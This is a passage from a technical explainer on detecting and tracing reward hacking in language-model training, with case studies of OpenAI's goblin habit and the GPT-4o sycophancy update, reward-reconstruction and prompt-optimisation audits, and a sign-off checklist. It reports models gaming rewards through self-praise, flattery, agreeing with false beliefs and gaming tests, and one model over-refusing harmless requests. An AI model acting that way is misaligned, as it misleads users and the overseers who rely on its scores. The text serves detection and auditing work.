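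People can rate only a tiny share of the possible plans. Leike and colleagues suggest using the reward model's uncertainty to decide when to ask people for ratings, but a reward model can be wrong about an unfamiliar outcome even when its uncertainty is low. They also propose training agents to search for the reward model's weaknesses, with a user reviewing each failure before it enters the training data. For actions that are never acceptable, they suggest blocking them instead of penalising them, because an agent may accept a penalty if it expects a larger reward later. Someone has to recognise in advance which actions are dangerous, and on complex tasks that person may need help from other AI systems.

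## Detecting exploitation and tracing its cause

Penalties, new labels and retraining all depend on someone noticing the exploit. In a training run, the first sign usually appears in the score curves, followed by changes in the wording of the outputs and disagreement between scorers, and finally by complaints from users. An exploit may not produce all of these signs, and none of them identifies the cause.

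### Proxy reward rises while quality stalls

A standard training dashboard plots the proxy reward and the KL divergence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that neither curve shows when quality starts to fall, because the reward keeps rising and the divergence stays within its limit. Detecting the decline requires a separate evaluation with a gold measure, which production teams often skip or run only on the final checkpoint.

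*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends tracking how closely proxy scores agree with independent judgements. If agreement weakens while the average proxy score rises, the team has less reason to trust the score. But a check on a fixed set of old outputs can keep showing close agreement after the agent's outputs have changed considerably, so the check should include some outputs from the current agent.

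The choice of quality test matters too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in a reward. One judge graded answers against a rubric, and a second added half a point whenever it found a planted feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise of the answer itself. They measured quality by the first judge's score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on eight combinations of feature and task, and it exploited the planted feature in six.

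One agent trained with a planted error learned to praise its own answers. Its score on a test of instruction-following, the skill it was being trained on, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, it scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the original model and 8.5 for an agent trained without the planted error. The researchers suspect that the grader gave higher scores for the same habits. On a medical task, the score of an agent that learned to add blessings rose from 42.8 to 43.2, but an agent trained without the planted error reached 47.4.

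### One feature keeps growing

A quality test may not detect a habit that does little harm in any single answer. A team can find such habits by recording average length, common openings, headings and frequent words at each checkpoint, both for all outputs and for the highest-scoring ones.

In the planted-error experiments, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began earliest with features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good answers. In five of the six runs, the share of outputs with the feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. A team that checks outputs only every few hundred steps may therefore not see an exploit until it is common.

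Counting covers only the features somebody chose to count. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call the pursuit of one artefact after another "whack-a-mole". They also caution that a warning measure becomes less reliable once developers use it to stop training or add it to the training loss, because optimisation then acts on the measure too.

Comparing early outputs with late ones requires no list of features. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, outputs and scores from training, but told it nothing about the planted errors. The agent compared checkpoints, guessed at the shortcut and narrowed down when it began. The best version found all six exploits, and its estimates of when they began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. Every run contained an exploit, so the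 comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

Signs of exploitation may appear even earlier inside the agent. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained agents on programming tasks whose tests they could game. Before the agents gamed the tests regularly, they learned to predict which programs the tests would accept and to reason about where acceptance and correctness differed. Probes of this ability forecast when exploitation would begin and how severe it would be, even while visible exploitation was rare. The ability also persisted when a reward for correct work suppressed the gaming, so an agent that rarely exploits its reward visibly may still have learned how.

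### Scorers drift apart

If a second scorer starts to disagree with the reward model, the agent may have found an error that only one of them makes. In the medical experiment on Rubric Dropout, the weaker and stronger judges increasingly disagreed in this way. Comparing how two scorers rank the same outputs is safer than comparing their raw scores, because reward-model scores have no natural zero.

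Agreement between scorers is weaker evidence because scorers, like the members of an ensemble, can share a bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases related to answer order and towards the styles of particular language models.

### Users complain

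Complaints from users don't depend on a scorer, but they arrive after release, and users seldom identify the fault. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), user complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar led the company to investigate the model's verbal habits. Users are also unlikely to complain about behaviour they enjoy, such as flattery.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

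Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, and no failed test or unusual training metric pointed to a cause. OpenAI found the probable cause through a series of comparisons:

| Question | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Has the habit grown? | Word use in ChatGPT before and after the launch of GPT-5.1 | "Goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% |
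| Where is it concentrated? | Each personality's share of goblin mentions and of all responses | The "Nerdy" personality gave 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of mentions |
| Which reward favours it? | Scores for outputs on the same task with and without the words | The Nerdy reward tended to favour the words in 76.2% of audited datasets |
| Has it spread? | Mention rates during training with and without the Nerdy instructions | Both rose by nearly the same proportion |
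| Is it in the training data? | A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 | Many contained goblins or gremlins |

The 175% increase is relative to a base that OpenAI does not give, and the level did not look especially alarming at the time. The first real lead was that mentions were concentrated in one personality, Nerdy, an optional setting that asked for playful language. It produced about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions explained part of the difference, but mentions also seemed to increase from one model release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

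OpenAI says it designed the reward signal to encourage the Nerdy personality and applied it only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. It doesn't say whether the signal came from a learned reward model, a hand-written rule, or a language model with a rubric. It also doesn't give the number of extra points the words earned or the number of datasets.

At least 21 datasets are needed to give 76.2%, with 16 of the 21 favouring the words. If the datasets were independent, a signal with no preference would favour the words in at least 16 of 21 only about 1% of the time. The preference is probably real, but the published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words. An answer that mentions a goblin is likely to be more playful in other ways too, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness.

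The signal also can't directly explain goblins in answers given without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards outputs that contain the habit, the company reuses some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the model then shows the habit more readily. The search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

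OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The explanation is well supported, but OpenAI's account doesn't include the final test, which would be measurements from a model trained after both the reward and the data were fixed.

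### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

The goblin investigation matched one habit to one reward signal. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flatter and agree with users, and the cause was harder to trace because the update combined several changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says these included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

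Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for the ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.5 points. With weights of 0.5 each, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. Only the weights have changed, so a team that tests each signal separately will not find the problem.

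OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The A/B tests, which gave the update to a small share of users, also looked good. But such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, so they partly measured the proxy again and could not be an independent check.

Expert testers had doubts about the model's tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later, and began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good.

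OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report a training run that removed only the ratings signal. The evidence for a particular cause is therefore weaker than in the goblin case, where OpenAI published a comparison of scores.

### Reconstructing the reward from a model's behaviour

OpenAI could examine its own reward signals, but an outside auditor may have only the trained model and the version from before reward training. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from samples from both models. Unlike Adversarial Reward Auditing, which adjusts the reward during training, IR3 examines a model after training.

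For each prompt, the researchers take one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one. They then train a network to pick out the trained model's response. If the network gives response i a score of Rᵢ, its probability that this response came from the trained model is

exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ).

If the trained model is the optimal policy under a KL penalty, a network that distinguishes its responses from the earlier model's as well as possible recovers r/β, the reward divided by the penalty coefficient, up to a constant for each prompt. For example, a response that the trained model writes 20 times as often as the earlier model scores about 3 points higher than one that both write equally often.

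Next, a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes internal activity with a few features from a large dictionary, splits this score into a sum of contributions from those features. The researchers compare each feature's contribution on known exploits with its usual contribution. They label a feature as exploiting if it raises the exploits' scores and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above normal. The contributions of the remaining features add up to the "clean" reward.

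In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When used to detect exploits, the exploiting part of the reward ranked a randomly chosen exploit above a randomly chosen honest output 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the proxy reward and 58% to 79% for simple rules. In a test of length bias, the features it found included repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

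Beigi and colleagues then retrained the model to seek the clean part of the reward and avoid the part earned by exploitation. In their synthetic test of overoptimisation, the gap between proxy and gold reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41, and the gold reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. In a test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about 91% of harmful ones.

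IR3 needs about 100 to 500 labelled exploits, so somebody must already know what the exploit looks like. The reward it reconstructs describes how the model's behaviour changed, whatever caused the change. If a model had picked up goblins only from reused outputs, IR3 could still reconstruct a reward for goblins. An auditor with access to the actual reward signals should therefore test those too.

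### Turning an exploit into a readable instruction

Prompt optimisation can reveal exploits that nobody has labelled. It searches for written instructions that earn more reward, without changing the model's parameters. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses an optimiser called GEPA. One language model attempts ten tasks, and a stronger one reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions. If the new version earns more reward on the same tasks, it joins a pool of candidates for further revision.

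They tested this on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the reward favoured agreement with false beliefs, but only for users who trusted AI uncritically. The highest-scoring instructions told the model to look for signs of such trust and never contradict users who showed them. In another, the model had to link two words through common phrases and criticise its own answer. The grader saw this criticism and could mark the answer down for it, so the highest-scoring instructions told the model to call every link valid and never express doubt.

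A monitor recognised exploits more often from instructions written by an optimiser than from the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. Among models that often exploited the word task, the monitor recognised the exploit from the instructions in 93% of cases when the optimiser had been asked to look for exploits, and in 32% when it had not, though the 32% comes from a single run. From the trained models' reasoning, it recognised the exploit in 1% of cases. The researchers had chosen exploits that require no reasoning, which puts monitoring of written reasoning at a disadvantage.

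A developer can then delete the lines that cause the exploitation. In the sycophancy task, one edit removed the instructions for trusting users and left the sensible advice for sceptical ones, which then applied to everyone. In the word task, deletion cut the exploitation rate from 47% to 25% and raised the true reward from 0.39 to 0.49. The language model that did the deleting was told which exploit to look for. When it was given only a general definition of exploitation, the rate fell only to 43%, because the model did not classify instructions such as those to omit the criticism as exploitation. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

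Instructions can also encourage an exploit without describing it. One prompt told the model to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Wahi also warns that readable instructions can have unexpected effects. He reports a separate incident in which corrupted labels led an optimiser to remove correct compliance rules. Reviewers should therefore read the optimiser's deletions as well as its additions.

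To investigate a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, a developer can show its answers and rewards to the optimiser, which writes instructions that imitate them. This significantly improved the search on the word task. But in two of the three tasks, no instructions fully matched the reward from reinforcement learning, so the search can miss exploits. A small bonus, perhaps like the one for goblins, might also be too small to detect above the noise of ten tasks. Prompt optimisation is better suited to finding large exploits before training than to proving that no exploits exist.

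### An audit recipe

The two-by-two comparison of proxy and gold reward can show whether the problem is in the reward or in the agent's training. If it is in the reward, or if a behavior is becoming more common for no clear reason, a controlled test can narrow down the cause.

1. Pick a suspected feature. Good candidates are features that have grown during training, especially in high-scoring outputs, and the biases that Fein and colleagues found in strong reward models.

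2. Build matched outputs with and without the feature. For the goblins, one could replace "a goblin in the code" with "a bug in the code" and leave the rest unchanged. Style is harder to isolate, because rewriting usually changes length as well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for making an answer vaguer and then rewriting it to be more precise at about the same length. Comparing two rewritten versions also reduces the risk that traces of rewriting affect only one side.

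3. Score both versions with each reward signal separately, and ask people to compare them. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers wrote similar pairs of answers to 1,000 new prompts, with the term "AI" in only one answer of each pair. The reward model's scores confirmed that it was biased towards the term. The bias was already present in the preference data, where only the preferred answer contained the term in about 41% of pairs.

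4. Test the feature in both directions. Adding it should raise the score, and removing it should lower the score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a suspected bias only if it passes such a test and the reward model disagrees with a clear human preference. Without the human comparison, an auditor could mistake a legitimate preference for a bias.

5. Retrain from the same checkpoint with the signal removed, and keep everything else the same. If the habit still grows, look for another source, such as reused outputs. When both the signal and the data are suspects, four short runs can separate them: one with both unchanged, one without the signal, one with filtered data and one with both changes. OpenAI removed the goblin signal and filtered the data together, which makes sense as a repair but can't show how much each change contributed.

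6. Measure other features in the new agent's outputs, because removing one error can make the agent exploit another.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show the danger behind the last step. They trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Agents trained without the penalty showed neither problem, so the penalty was the cause.

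They also prove that an auditor can't use scores on a fixed set of outputs to tell a successful repair from one that shifts the problem elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every output in the set. The auditor has to measure several features of outputs from the newly optimised policy. None of the 30 published repair studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that its repair worked. They recommend testing a repair with at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

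### Before signing off a training run

Someone who has to approve a run can ask the team for the following:

- Gold scores for several checkpoints on the task the agent was training for, with the reason for choosing the final checkpoint.
- The words, openings and formatting that have grown most since the start of training, with an explanation for each large increase.
- A list of all reward signals and their weights, including any changes since the last release, and a test of the signals in combination.
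- A random sample of outputs for people to read from every product setting, including settings in which a particular reward signal did not apply.
- The source of any model-written examples in the training data, and the results of a search for known bad habits.
- For each repaired exploit, measurements of other features in the retrained agent's outputs.
- Any concerns from testers, even vague ones, and the name of the person who can stop the release because of them.
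- A previous version that is ready to restore, and an estimate of how long the rollback would take.
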